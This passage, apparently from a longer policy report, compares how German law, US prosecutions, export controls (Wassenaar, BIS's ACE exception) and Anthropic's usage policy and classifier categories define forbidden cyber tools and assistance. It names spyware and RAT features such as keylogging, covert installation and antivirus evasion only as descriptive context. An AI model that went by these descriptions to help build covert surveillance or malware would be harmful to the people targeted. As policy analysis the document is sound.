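Germany's version, section 202c of its Criminal Code, came into force in August 2007. It originally carried up to a year in prison for anyone who prepared to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose was that crime. Other sections extend the rule to altering data and computer sabotage. *Stellungnahme Stuckenberg*, an expert opinion on the draft, warned that even harmless everyday programs can serve such crimes, so being suitable for crime must not be enough for a program to be covered. The government agreed, but its explanatory memorandum said that a program would qualify if crime was one of its purposes. Parliament's legal committee preferred a narrower test, under which the program's purpose had to be "primarily" criminal.

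Three people challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. One managed a company that ran penetration tests, another taught computer security in Berlin, and the third was a Linux user who worried about having nmap, a common network scanner, on his computer. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) dismissed their complaints as inadmissible on the ground that the law did not apply to what they were doing, which gave them most of what they wanted.

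The judges held that a program's purpose is different from its suitability, even its particular suitability, for crime. Someone must have developed or modified the program intending to use it for the listed offences. That intention must show outwardly, for example in the program itself or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. The judges left the details to the criminal courts. They added that punishing people for suitability alone would go beyond the statute's wording, which the German constitution forbids.

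The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. The court partly avoided this objection by focusing on the developer's intention. But developers are often anonymous, and later users don't inherit their intentions. The penetration tester's case raised this problem because some of his tools came from anonymous hacker forums. The judges accepted that criminals had probably written those tools for crime. He could still obtain them because he used them on systems whose owners had hired him, and so was not preparing an offence.

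The result protects testers well, but only because a second condition, the user's own intent, corrects the first. The teacher knew that a few students misused the tools he gave them, but this did not matter for nmap, which falls outside the law. If he had handed out actual malware with the same knowledge, a court would have had to decide whether he accepted the crimes that might follow, because the judges followed the prevailing view that such acceptance is enough for intent.

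### Inferring purpose from sales and support

Two American prosecutions show where evidence of a tool's purpose usually comes from. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, sold a $25 remote administration tool called NanoCore. It could log keystrokes, retrieve stored passwords, copy files, switch on a webcam and show the user's screen. The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* notes that some of these features resembled those of GoToMyPC, a commercial product. Security experts who examined NanoCore found nothing in the code to disprove his claim that he wrote it for lawful use. One of them, Anthony Kasza of Palo Alto Networks, said that such features "are not inherently malicious or benign".

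The prosecution therefore relied heavily on how Huddleston did business. He announced and supported NanoCore on HackForums, a site whose users openly discussed breaking into computers, and prosecutors named the site eight times in the indictment. He also ran Net Seal, a licensing system that Zachary Shames used to sell a keystroke logger called Limitless. Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston. According to the indictment, as quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2017), more than 3,000 people bought Limitless and used it on over 16,000 computers. Prosecutors also cited group chat logs.

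Huddleston also had evidence in his favour. He told customers that illegal use was forbidden, disabled the copies of people who boasted of it, and eventually removed the password and keystroke features. Customers complained that the tool had become useless for crime. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint, was sceptical because Net Seal was also a payment system, and its power to disable copies protected the seller's income against piracy and cancelled payments. Disabling a copy could therefore have been a sincere attempt to stop illegal use or a routine way to enforce payment.

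No jury had to choose between these accounts, because Huddleston pleaded guilty and admitted that he intended malicious use. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison, according to *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2018). The case is therefore good evidence of what prosecutors look for, but we can infer little from it about how much a court would require. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not think the complaint treated selling such tools as illegal in itself, and he called the question of intent "extraordinarily fact-specific".

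LuminosityLink's purpose was clearer than NanoCore's, because its features, advertising and customer support all indicated that it was meant for break-ins. Colton Grubbs, of Kentucky, sold the tool for about $40 to more than 6,000 customers. His marketing stressed that it could install itself without notifying the victim and get past anti-malware programs, and he admitted helping customers who wanted to use it for break-ins. He too pleaded guilty, and he received a 30-month sentence in 2018. In NanoCore's case the same kinds of evidence conflicted, and a rule based on purpose will have many cases like it.

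### Consent and covertness

A drafter can narrow a definition by the target's consent instead of the maker's purpose. Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, restricts the US government's own use of commercial spyware. It defines such spyware as a complete, commercially supplied software suite that lets its operator gain remote access to a computer without the consent of the computer's user, administrator or owner. The access must be for obtaining content, recording sound or video, or tracking the computer's location.

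The order does not require a product to evade antivirus software, so one that hides only from the person holding the phone can qualify. This closes the gap that request D exposed in the Wassenaar text. The words "complete suite" exclude single exploits and research prototypes. The difficulty is deciding whose consent counts. An employer owns the laptop that an employee uses, and one spouse may administer the other's phone. If the owner's consent is enough, the definition excludes some of the most common domestic spying, but if everyone must agree, it may cover ordinary workplace monitoring.

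The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, uses covertness to narrow its definition. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for the covert surveillance of natural persons through data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the end-use clause in Article 5, an exporter needs a licence even for items on no control list if the authorities warn that the buyer may intend them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters who discover such a risk through their own checks must report it.

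The European Commission's 2024 guidelines treat surveillance as covert when the person under surveillance can't perceive it. They read "specially designed" to mean designed mainly for covert surveillance, even if the item has other uses. An official therefore needs evidence about the product to apply the definition and evidence about the customer to apply the end-use clause. The evidence about the customer is closer to what worried people about FinFisher, but an exporter can avoid learning much about its customers.

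Covertness and lack of consent don't always occur together. Employees may know about monitoring software but have no real choice about it, and a phone's owner may agree to location sharing and then forget it is on. Covertness is the more practical test for anyone judging software, because hidden processes and missing notifications are features of the program, while consent depends on the people involved.

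In an October 2014 paper, Bratus and colleagues proposed a definition that included consent. They would replace "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning software designed to transmit data that it did not create. The definition makes exceptions if the data's creator, or the machine's user or administrator, gives informed permission, or if the system provides the data as part of its routine and expected behaviour. Permission is informed only when someone gives it explicitly through an interface that makes clear what the software will access, why, and who will receive the data. The definition also covers software that sends data out of a network without direction from that network's users or administrators.

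The redraft is based on the sound observation that remote surveillance is of little use unless the data reaches the watcher. It would exempt Detours, BlackIce and most exploits, since none of them has to send a user's files to someone else. The paper considers spyware that stores the data it collects on the device, but dismisses it as impractical because someone would have to retrieve the device.

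The redraft has two serious flaws. First, it would control surveillance software directly, which would bring back the problem that the two-step Wassenaar structure was meant to solve. A researcher sending a colleague a sample of FinSpy would be exporting exfiltration software. Second, the interface requirement catches penetration testing payloads that copy files from a target, because the target's owner agrees to the test in a signed contract and not on a screen. Yet an administrator's permission is enough, so an abusive partner who controls a phone's settings could lawfully install spyware under this text. The paper also says advertisers have nothing to fear, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that permission must identify every recipient.

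### Sorting an attack into its components

Trey Herr and Paul Rosenzweig proposed classifying malicious software by its components rather than by motive or permission. The components are a propagation method, which carries the software to its target; an exploit, which gets it past the target's defences; and a payload, which does what the attacker wants. Ruohonen and Kimppa count Herr and Rosenzweig among the scholars who have been cautious about recommending policy in this area, and the scheme is more useful for describing software than for deciding what to forbid.

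It describes real software well. In the FinFisher catalogue, the FinFly products are propagation and FinSpy is the payload. A proof-of-concept exploit, as in request B, has a harmless payload or none; researchers conventionally make theirs open the calculator. A rule that treated a harmless demonstration differently from an exploit joined to a working implant would spare most of the everyday research that the 2013 text put in doubt, and applying it would require no evidence beyond the code.

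But payloads are easy to swap because tools like Metasploit let a tester choose the exploit and the payload separately. Anyone who has the exploit can replace a payload that merely opens the calculator with a harmful one. A component's type alone doesn't make it harmful, either. A payload that encrypts files contains the same encryption routine as a backup product, and a program that copies itself to every machine on a network may be installing an update. The classification becomes informative when somebody can see the parts together, so an official can learn more from a seller's full catalogue than from any one item in it.

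### Requests C, D and E under the three conditions

| Request | Purpose | Consent or covertness | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: hooking library for a security product | Outside, though a US exporter may need documents to prove it | Outside: the customer knowingly installs the product | No clear category: hooks occur in payloads and in defences |
| D: hidden remote administration tool | Covered if the design, marketing or support reveals a criminal aim | Covered by the US and EU definitions if it is a finished product made for spying | A payload, much like a support tool except for the hiding |
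| E: encrypt files, delete backups | Covered by Article 6 if its main purpose is extortion or sabotage | Outside: it watches nobody and need not transmit data | A destructive payload, perhaps with propagation |

The covertness criterion works best for D and doesn't address E, because all three texts in that column were written for spyware. A consent rule could cover ransomware if it applied to damage as well as access. The Budapest Convention does this by requiring that interference with data be "without right", which excludes an owner who wipes their own machines.

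### What a model sees in one conversation

Much of the evidence against Huddleston arose after he had written the code. A model helping him in 2012 would have had a list of features and perhaps his hope that school IT administrators would buy the tool, but not the forum, the payments or the support chats. Since experts with the finished program couldn't rule out a lawful purpose, a model with only the request could hardly have done so. It would have had to either help him or refuse a whole class of ordinary products.

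A conversation with a model resembles one kind of evidence that export officials accept, documents from the time of development. But contracts and marketing plans are hard to fake because a company draws them up to do business with other people, whereas a user can easily tell a model that a program is for a school. Admissions therefore deserve more weight than assurances. If a user says that the phone belongs to a former partner, that is close to the evidence a prosecutor looks for. A user's claim to own the phone adds very little.

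A model can more easily use the German court's other kind of outward sign, purpose visible in the program itself. In request E, the model can check who will hold the decryption key. A company encrypting its own files needs to keep the key, and a program that sends the only copy elsewhere and leaves a payment demand has no plausible use in backup. In request D, the hiding is part of the request. These signs are strongest in finished designs and weak in fragments, so a user who asks for the encryption routine and the deletion routine on separate days reveals less than one who asks for both together.

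A model can't ask the target's owner for permission, but it can build a permission request into the software. For request D, it could offer a remote administration tool with a visible notice and a prompt that names the operator and the scope of access, which is close to what Bratus and colleagues meant by informed permission. Most support staff would lose little by accepting this version. A competent programmer could remove the notice afterwards, so the safeguard works best against people who need the model to do the programming.

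A model working as an agent in a company's files has access to more information than a chat model does. Those files may include the sales page, customer complaints and deployment scripts, much the same material that prosecutors used against the sellers of remote administration tools. But the user still decides which files the model can access, and the model, unlike a court, cannot compel the user to hand over the rest.

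## How exclusions and licence exceptions changed the export rule

Governments revised the 2013 control by exempting legitimate work through exclusions and licence exceptions, but kept its broad definition of intrusion software. An exclusion removes something from a control entry, so it needs no licence under that entry. A licence exception leaves the item controlled but allows its export without a licence under certain conditions, which in this rule depend mostly on who receives it. The first US attempt at the rule, in 2015, had very little of either.

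### The proposal of May 2015

In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence to export the new items to any country except Canada. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions would apply, and the main one left covered exports to or for the US government. BIS also would not offer the exception for mass-market software, the US counterpart of the Wassenaar exemption for software that anyone can buy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) complained that the proposal disregarded Wassenaar's general exemptions and went much further than the British version of the control.

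BIS also said it would look favourably on applications to export to US companies and most of their foreign subsidiaries, to contract partners in certain allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would decide other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. But by default it would refuse anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet patched, usually because the maker doesn't know about it. Applicants had to explain how their product kept such capabilities out, or say that it had them, and BIS could ask for the relevant source code.

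The agency wrote that it did not know what effect all this would have. It expected to make up for the missing exceptions by issuing broad licences. It asked companies how many licence applications they would have to file and whether the rule would hurt their vulnerability research.

### Almost 300 comments

BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its later summary, the main objections were that the entries were too broad and described their targets inaccurately, that the licensing burden on legitimate business was heavy and unnecessary, and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

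Symantec's complaint illustrates the first objection. Cheri McGuire, a Symantec vice president, told Congress that the company's security products hook into the operating system, run in the background and intercept data. This is the technique in request C. BIS had not defined "rootkit", and McGuire (2016) argued in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that, on a common understanding of the word, these products had rootkit capabilities, as did help desks' remote-control tools. She added that most of what penetration testers find are zero-days. BIS would therefore, by default, have refused licences for sharing tools built around the most urgent discoveries.

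McGuire overstated her case when she said that the rule covered virtually all security products, including antivirus software. Her reading gives almost no weight to the evasion clause. BIS said that penetration testing tools were the only defensive products it knew of that the proposal would cover. Sergey Bratus, the Dartmouth researcher who had co-written the 2014 critiques, gave other examples. One was a tool released by Cisco that exploited a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover the victim's decryption key. Bratus (2015) thought that any software specially designed to deliver such a tool would need a licence. He also named malware sandboxes, the isolated machines in which analysts run captured malware and exchange messages with it, because the 2013 text covered anything specially designed to "communicate with" intrusion software.

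Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the proposed rule would require the company to get thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Google's engineers work in many countries and discuss vulnerabilities by email, in code reviews, in bug trackers and sometimes in person. Each of those exchanges could count as an export. The post gives no calculation for this figure, and Google had reason to choose a high one. Still, a very large number is believable because the proposal had no exception for conversations within a company. Google asked for that exception, and for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer.

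The objection about research was the hardest to answer. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, so explaining an unpublished technique to them could be an export. Publishing first was often impossible. For example, his group could study the devices that run electricity grids only because it had signed confidentiality agreements with their makers. BIS tried to reassure researchers that the rule did not control information about a vulnerability and its causes, but Bratus replied that a detailed account of what causes an unknown flaw is the same knowledge that lets someone exploit it. Martin and Willis also doubted the reassurance. If Bratus was right, a rule based only on the content of a message can't distinguish a bug report from an attacker's instructions.

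Bratus also noted that BIS had added the presumption of refusal itself and could drop it, whereas the words "communicate with" came from the Wassenaar text. McGuire likewise urged the government to renegotiate that text, though she thought the real issue was the user's intent and complained that the State Department had refused to discuss it.

### What the Wassenaar states changed in 2017

BIS withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed altogether. According to Hinck, the other Wassenaar members would not agree even to narrower wording that December, but they accepted three changes a year later.

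**"Command and control"** replaced "operation" and "communication" in the control entries. The change should exempt most malware sandboxes, since analysts use them to observe malware and rarely to direct it. It did not exempt the exploit generators that the 2014 critics had wanted to protect, because the words "generation" and "delivery" stayed.

**Disclosure and incident response.** A note now excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entries. The first term means identifying, reporting or analysing a vulnerability with people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. The second means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the same kind of people. The drafters based the exclusions on who receives the information and why, without trying to describe how a bug report differs from attack instructions.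 The note covers only know-how, so a tool for delivering exploits stays controlled even when a defender needs it.

**Software updates.** The last change excludes software that only provides updates, on two conditions. It must operate only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator. After the update, the updated program must not be intrusion software or a tool controlled by 4D004. The first condition helps companies that patch other firms' abandoned products, which according to McGuire often means using an exploit to install the patch. It also helps hot-patching tools that get past ASLR. The second condition stops a spyware seller from calling its installer an updater. An awkward side effect is that if an official thinks a security product's hooks make it intrusion software, the tool that updates it doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

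Katie Moussouris, a security professional who advised the US delegation, welcomed the changes as fixes for the industry's complaints. Hinck was more cautious because the broad definition remained and could still cover legitimate tools that aren't used for disclosure or incident response.

### License Exception ACE, step by step

The United States wrote the revised control into its own rules in October 2021. Alongside it BIS created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. The rule took effect in March 2022 after a delay, and BIS revised ACE that May. An exporter works through it roughly in this order:

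1. **Item.** Is anything in the package a controlled "cybersecurity item"? These are mainly the tools in 4A005 and 4D004, the related technology, and the network surveillance systems from the French proposal. If nothing is, the exporter doesn't need ACE.
2. **Country.** ACE never covers exports to Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which are the embargoed states, or releases to their nationals inside the United States.
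3. **Government or private recipient.** Country Group D lists countries that raise concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. ACE generally doesn't cover exports to their governments. Private recipients face a restriction only in two of its subgroups, D:1 (national security) and D:5 (arms embargoes). China is one of the countries concerned.
4. **Favoured recipient.** In those two subgroups a private recipient still qualifies for the intrusion tools and technology if it is a US subsidiary, a bank or other financial firm, an insurer, or a civil medical institution. Others qualify for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
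5. **Known misuse.** ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator.

The restriction in step 3 on non-government recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries doesn't apply to deemed exports. A Chinese graduate student at Dartmouth can therefore discuss unpublished exploit techniques with a supervisor without a licence, unless the student is acting for a government. A student from an embargoed country can't rely on ACE.

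The last step does more to separate spyware from testing tools than anything in the definition. A penetration tester has the owner's permission, but a police force that installs FinSpy on a suspect's phone does not, and the text has no exemption for court-approved surveillance. Read literally, ACE never covers a product like FinSpy when the seller knows the customer will use it covertly, even if the customer is the police force of a close ally. The seller can still apply for a licence, and an official then reviews the sale. This is close to what McGuire asked for, except that the test is now what the exporter has reason to know about the user's plans. Some exporters asked BIS when they would have reason to know about unauthorised surveillance. BIS referred them to its general advice on knowing one's customer and declined to write guidance specific to the field.

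Most of the May 2022 revision concerned step 3. Commenters had called the term "government end user" vague, and BIS replied with a long illustrative list. It includes intelligence agencies, ministries of defence, public libraries, postal services, patent offices and departments of sport. State-owned utilities and airports also count. A company counts as partly state-owned once a government controls 25% of its voting shares. A state-owned hospital doesn't count as a government end user, because favoured recipients are exempt from the term.

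The revision also corrected a mistake in the 2021 text, which had let exporters send any controlled item to police and judicial bodies in certain Group D countries. BIS had meant to allow only evidence from a hacked system. Another mistake remained in August 2026, when the opening paragraph of eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* still cited paragraph (c)(4) for the bar on unauthorised use, which is in (c)(5).

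### One exploit and three recipients

Suppose a researcher in the United States has found a flaw and wants to send three unpublished things abroad: a proof-of-concept exploit, a write-up of how to develop it, and a tool that delivers it to a target. The table covers cases where no recipient is on a list of barred parties and the researcher has no reason to expect misuse.

| Part of the package | Software vendor in Germany | Private firm in China | Chinese government agency |
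|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Write-up | No licence: the disclosure exclusion applies, and ACE would cover it anyway | No licence if the firm is responsible for the fix or is a favoured recipient. Otherwise licence | No licence if the agency is responsible for the fix. Otherwise licence |
| Delivery tool | No licence, under ACE | No licence if the firm needs it to fix the flaw or is a favoured recipient. Otherwise licence | Licence, even if the agency wants to fix the flaw |

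The German case is easy because BIS addresses it in its FAQs. A researcher may privately disclose an exploit to a foreign vendor without authorisation, along with the information needed to understand it. Google and others had asked for this in 2015.

For the private firm in China, the answer depends on whether it is responsible for fixing the flaw, as it would be if it made the affected software. BIS's examples of people with that responsibility also include system administrators, incident response teams and organisers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. A firm that collects exploits for resale does not have that responsibility, and neither does a customer who only wants to become better at security. BIS explicitly rejects wanting better security as a justification, because every country has many companies that want it and are not responsible for fixing anything.

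Under the 2021 rule, the exclusion for technology applies regardless of the type of recipient, so a write-up that a government agency needs in order to fix its own systems is not a controlled item. A careful researcher could still conclude that the write-up needs a licence, because BIS's FAQs state that exports of cybersecurity items to Group D governments "require a license even if the export is for 'vulnerability disclosure'". That warning applies to the delivery tool. To avoid the mistake, the researcher has to know that an exclusion comes before a licence exception, and has to find the explanation in the preamble to the 2021 rule.

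The exploit, arguably the most dangerous part of the package, needs no licence in any of the three cases, because the entries still don't control intrusion software itself. ACE's bar on unauthorised use doesn't apply either, because an exporter doesn't need ACE for something that isn't controlled. Other rules may still apply. For example, BIS warns that military exploits can fall under the separate US controls on arms.

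Real exchanges can also have mixed audiences. In one of BIS's examples, a security professional plans to train the incident responders of a corporate partner in a D:1 country, which ACE covers. If the partner then says that a few government officials will attend, perhaps with technical consultants, the trainer needs a licence before releasing controlled material to that audience.

### What industry still objected to

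The 2021 rule received only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The drop suggests that the revision had fixed the worst problems, though people may also have commented less because the text was harder to understand and the comment period was shorter.

Some commenters found the disclosure exclusion too narrow, because researchers often share exploit techniques before anyone has a particular flaw to fix, and defenders want information that helps prevent incidents, not only what is strictly necessary for responding to one. BIS kept the definitions and answered that much of what the commenters described, such as attackers' tactics or the names of vulnerable products, was never controlled. That answer is fair for threat reports, but it doesn't help someone who wants to share a new method of writing exploits with colleagues who have no patch to prepare. ACE covers that exchange if the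 colleagues are in Germany, but probably not if they work for a private security firm in China.

One company objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters worked for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this, and kept the requirement. Without it, a Group D government could get controlled items through a contractor. A company with a compliance department can manage the check, but it may be impossible for an independent researcher who knows a correspondent only by a username. The easiest response for that researcher is to stop replying.

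BIS responded to several comments by promising more guidance. The FAQs from February 2022 already answer 34 questions. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022), a guide for lawyers, says ACE contains "a complex series of limitations and conditions". Each exclusion removed some legitimate work from the licensing system, but researchers first had to work out whether it applied to them.

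### What BIS's shipment figures measure

BIS estimated that the whole rule would cost exporters $2,520 a year in paperwork. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had offered a better number.

BIS had customs data for control entries that already existed. Exporters reported 980 shipments under those entries in 2020, worth about $39 million. Of these, 120 went to countries in groups D:1 or D:5, and BIS assumed that each would need a licence application.

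BIS had no data for the new entries, so it started from US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services in 2019, worth $55.7 billion. It multiplied this by 12.1%, the share of all US exports that need a licence, and assumed an average shipment of $40,000, which implies about 168,000 shipments. It estimated that 0.6% of them, or 1,010, would be eligible for ACE and that 0.03%, or 50, would need an application. The total came to 170 applications a year, which would cost $2,520 at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour.

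The first part is decent evidence that few recorded shipments go to the restricted countries. The second part is mostly guesswork. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees but didn't publish how it derived the 0.6% and 0.03%, and the starting figure measures exports of services, which the export rules don't control. The estimate does show that BIS expected exporters to use the exception about twenty times for every licence application they filed under the new entries.

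None of this measures the burden that researchers complained about. The $2,520 is the cost of filling in forms, and BIS counted the cost of using ACE as zero because ACE involves no form. The total leaves out the exporter who spends two days and pays a lawyer to establish that no licence is necessary, and the researcher who gives up on a collaboration. Emails and bug reports don't show up in customs data. Google's forecast of thousands of licences isn't a fair comparison either, because it concerned the 2015 proposal, which had no ACE and no exclusion for disclosure.

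The text of ACE did not change between May 2022 and August 2026. That could mean that the rule works, or that it affects few people with influence. Much better evidence would come from the number of licences BIS has granted and refused under these entries, any penalties, and a survey of researchers who avoided foreign colleagues. The rulemaking documents of 2021 and 2022 contain only forecasts of such things, and the parties who made them, on both sides, had an interest in the answer.

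### The six requests after the revision

Exclusions and exceptions can only narrow a rule, so the revision reduced over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. The control still does not cover Request A.

Request B benefits most from these changes. The exploit never needed a licence, and the know-how behind it no longer needs one when it goes to someone responsible for fixing the flaw. BIS's examples include a system administrator who wants to check a patch.

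On a broad reading, the security product with hooks in Request C is still intrusion software, and its management console still has command and control over it. But ACE now lets the vendor sell the console in most countries, and to banks and hospitals in China. An ordinary Chinese manufacturer may have to wait for a licence.

For request D, the console of a hidden remote administration tool remains controlled if the tool evades monitoring. A seller who knows that customers will spy with the tool cannot use the exception, because of the bar on unauthorised use. If a US company tried to repeat Hacking Team's sale to Sudan's intelligence service today, the exception would not apply, both because of that bar and because Sudan is a restricted country, according to Law360.

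Requests E and F show the limits of the method most clearly. Ransomware makes data unavailable and a flood of traffic makes a server unavailable, and ACE's bar on unauthorised use expressly mentions availability. That wording fits both requests better than anything in the 2013 definition, but it belongs to an exception to a control that covers neither program, so it never applies.

An AI developer copying this design would start with a broad refusal and add exclusions for defensive work. Some of the conditions would transfer well, since a model can distinguish a report to a vendor from a manual for breaking in. Most of ACE, however, depends on the recipient's country, ownership and job. A request doesn't reliably reveal these, so a developer would have to check its users to learn them.

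## How AI usage policies define forbidden cyber assistance

An AI developer's usage policy is written for users, who know whose computers they are working on, so the developer can make permission the main test. A classifier has only text to work from, and text seldom shows whether anyone gave permission. Anthropic has published a usage policy based mostly on permission and a separate list for its classifiers based mostly on technique, and the two conflict in places. OpenAI defines cyber abuse in one sentence, by the damage it does.

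### Anthropic's eight prohibitions

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 lists eight prohibited uses under the heading "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems Without Authorization". The table shows what each one depends on.

| Prohibited use | Basis |
|---|---|
| Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation | Capability and authorisation |
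| Gaining unauthorised access or privileges, by technical attack or by deceiving people | Authorisation |
| Creating or installing tools designed to intercept communications or monitor devices without the owner's authorisation | Capability, purpose and authorisation |
| Developing persistent, unauthorised remote access tools designed to work below normal security levels, such as altered firmware | Capability, purpose and authorisation |
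| Creating automated tools designed to compromise many systems without authorisation | Capability, purpose and authorisation |
| Bypassing security controls, such as login systems, endpoint protection or monitoring tools, without authorisation | Capability and authorisation |
| Creating or distributing malware, ransomware or other malicious code | Label |
| Carrying out denial-of-service attacks, or developing tools for them or for managing botnets (networks of hijacked machines) | Label and purpose |

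The last two items have no authorisation condition. The malware item has the usual weakness of a label, because anyone applying it to request E, the program that encrypts files and deletes backups, must first decide whether the program is ransomware.

In the monitoring item, "without authorization" could describe either the monitoring or the creation of the tool. It makes more sense as a description of the monitoring. The item then covers tools meant for spying on devices whose owners haven't agreed, which is a purpose test much like the one in the Budapest Convention. If the phrase described creating the tool, the item would miss most spyware developers, because a programmer is authorized to write software on their own laptop.

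The item requires only the owner's permission, which an employer or a controlling spouse may have. A separate section on surveillance fills much of this gap by forbidding users to track a person's location, communications or online activity without that person's consent, or to build tools to do so. An employer who secretly monitors staff on company laptops could therefore comply with the computer section and still break the policy.

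### The exception for authorised research

The computer section ends with an exception for security research, testing and tool development. The work must comply with the law and meet one of three conditions: it takes place on systems the user owns or operates, the system's owner has authorised it, or it falls within the scope of an authorised bug bounty programme or vulnerability disclosure policy. The first condition is broad enough that, under the policy, a researcher can look for flaws in a commercial product installed on their own machine even if the manufacturer objects.

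The exception applies to the whole section, so it also qualifies the two items that lack an authorisation condition. It covers a security team that writes mock ransomware to test its own backups, and an engineer who floods their own server. But a spyware author also develops tools on a system they own. To exclude that author, the exception must be read as covering only *security* tool development, which makes it depend on purpose again.

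The exception doesn't extend to other sections. The fraud section prohibits generating content for phishing, extortion and malware, among other things, and has no research exception of its own. Read literally, the policy allows the team's mock ransomware under one section and bans it under another. Anthropic probably meant the fraud section to cover only fraud, but a user can't be certain of that from the text.

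### From the 2023 policy to the 2026 update

In 2023 Anthropic prohibited users from violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of any computer system, and banned malware alongside scams and phishing. In August 2025 it announced a dedicated section on computer and network compromise, citing the risks of its new coding agents, and said it still supported finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. The section took effect that September under the heading "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems", according to *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*.

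The 2026 version added "Without Authorization" to the heading. The old heading, read alone, would have forbidden every penetration test, although Anthropic had already endorsed testing with consent. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's changes as clarifications, and this was one.

Enforcement changed more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions and found that Anthropic could previously act if it "learned" of a violation, but can now act if it "suspects" one may have occurred. It can also now use milder responses, including a warning. A security professional whose work resembles an attack has reason to worry about the lower threshold, but benefits from another change. Anthropic now states that encountering a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, so a user can comply with the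 policy and still be blocked from getting help it permits.

Anthropic's guidance for AI agents does not match its main usage policy. As of April 2026, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibited installing malware or backdoors only "without authorization", but it prohibited all commands that attempt privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than one was given). The main policy instead prohibits malware and backdoors unconditionally and privilege escalation only without authorization. Anthropic describes the agent guidance as supplementary, so the main policy presumably prevails, but a penetration tester who read only the guidance would think that a routine part of the job was forbidden.

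### Four categories for the classifiers

In July 2026, Anthropic published the rules its classifiers were meant to apply to Claude Fable 5. The rules divided cybersecurity requests into four categories, each with its own test.

*Prohibited use* covers actions that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. Anthropic gives three alternative reasons for including an action: it has relatively little direct defensive benefit, it is overtly criminal, or it contributes to very great harm. The list includes:

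- destructive acts such as ransomware, wiping data and denial of service;
- physical sabotage by digital means;
- evading antivirus and endpoint security products;
- command and control;
- removing stolen data from its owner's devices;
- writing, improving or debugging malware, and delivering it;
- attacks on the internet's own infrastructure, such as its routing and naming systems.

Some of these entries describe a result, such as sabotaging a water plant, which is harmful whatever the method. Others describe a technique, such as "packing", which means compressing or encrypting a program so that its code is hard to inspect. Packing is listed under evasion, although ordinary software companies also use it to protect their products from copying. Anthropic published no estimate of what either side gains from each item, so the asymmetry is an expert judgment that outsiders cannot check.

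*High-risk dual use* covers penetration testing, exploit development, stealing or guessing passwords, and moving from one compromised machine to the next. Professionals do these things during security assessments because attackers do them. According to Anthropic, legitimate and malicious uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anthropic expected to block the whole category until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. It knowingly accepted that this would block legitimate work, because no description of the techniques could have avoided that.

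*Low-risk dual use* is work that tends towards defence, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing the protocols that encrypt web traffic. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin. *Benign use* has little or no potential for abuse, and includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and responding to incidents. Anthropic regards any block on this work as a mistake.

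Finding and fixing vulnerabilities falls into three of the four categories. Fixing a simple or already identified flaw is benign. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other models or tools could find it, and high-risk if they could not. The request may be worded the same in each case, since a user who asks for a code review doesn't know in advance what the model will find. The classifier must therefore either predict the category from the request or inspect the answer.

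### Defence evasion, malware analysis and other odd placements

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as defence evasion and data exfiltration. A company testing its endpoint security product has to run something that tries to get past it. Anthropic still prohibits these techniques because they can cause harm and are often used in real attacks.

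That is a defensible choice, but it conflicts with another of the company's definitions. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which covered its other models, defined prohibited use as activity that is "almost always used maliciously" and has little or no legitimate defensive application. Evasion can't meet that test if defenders use it regularly, though it can still meet the Fable 5 test because attackers may gain more from it than defenders do. Anthropic therefore used "prohibited" for two different tests, and only the Fable 5 test explains why evasion is on the list.

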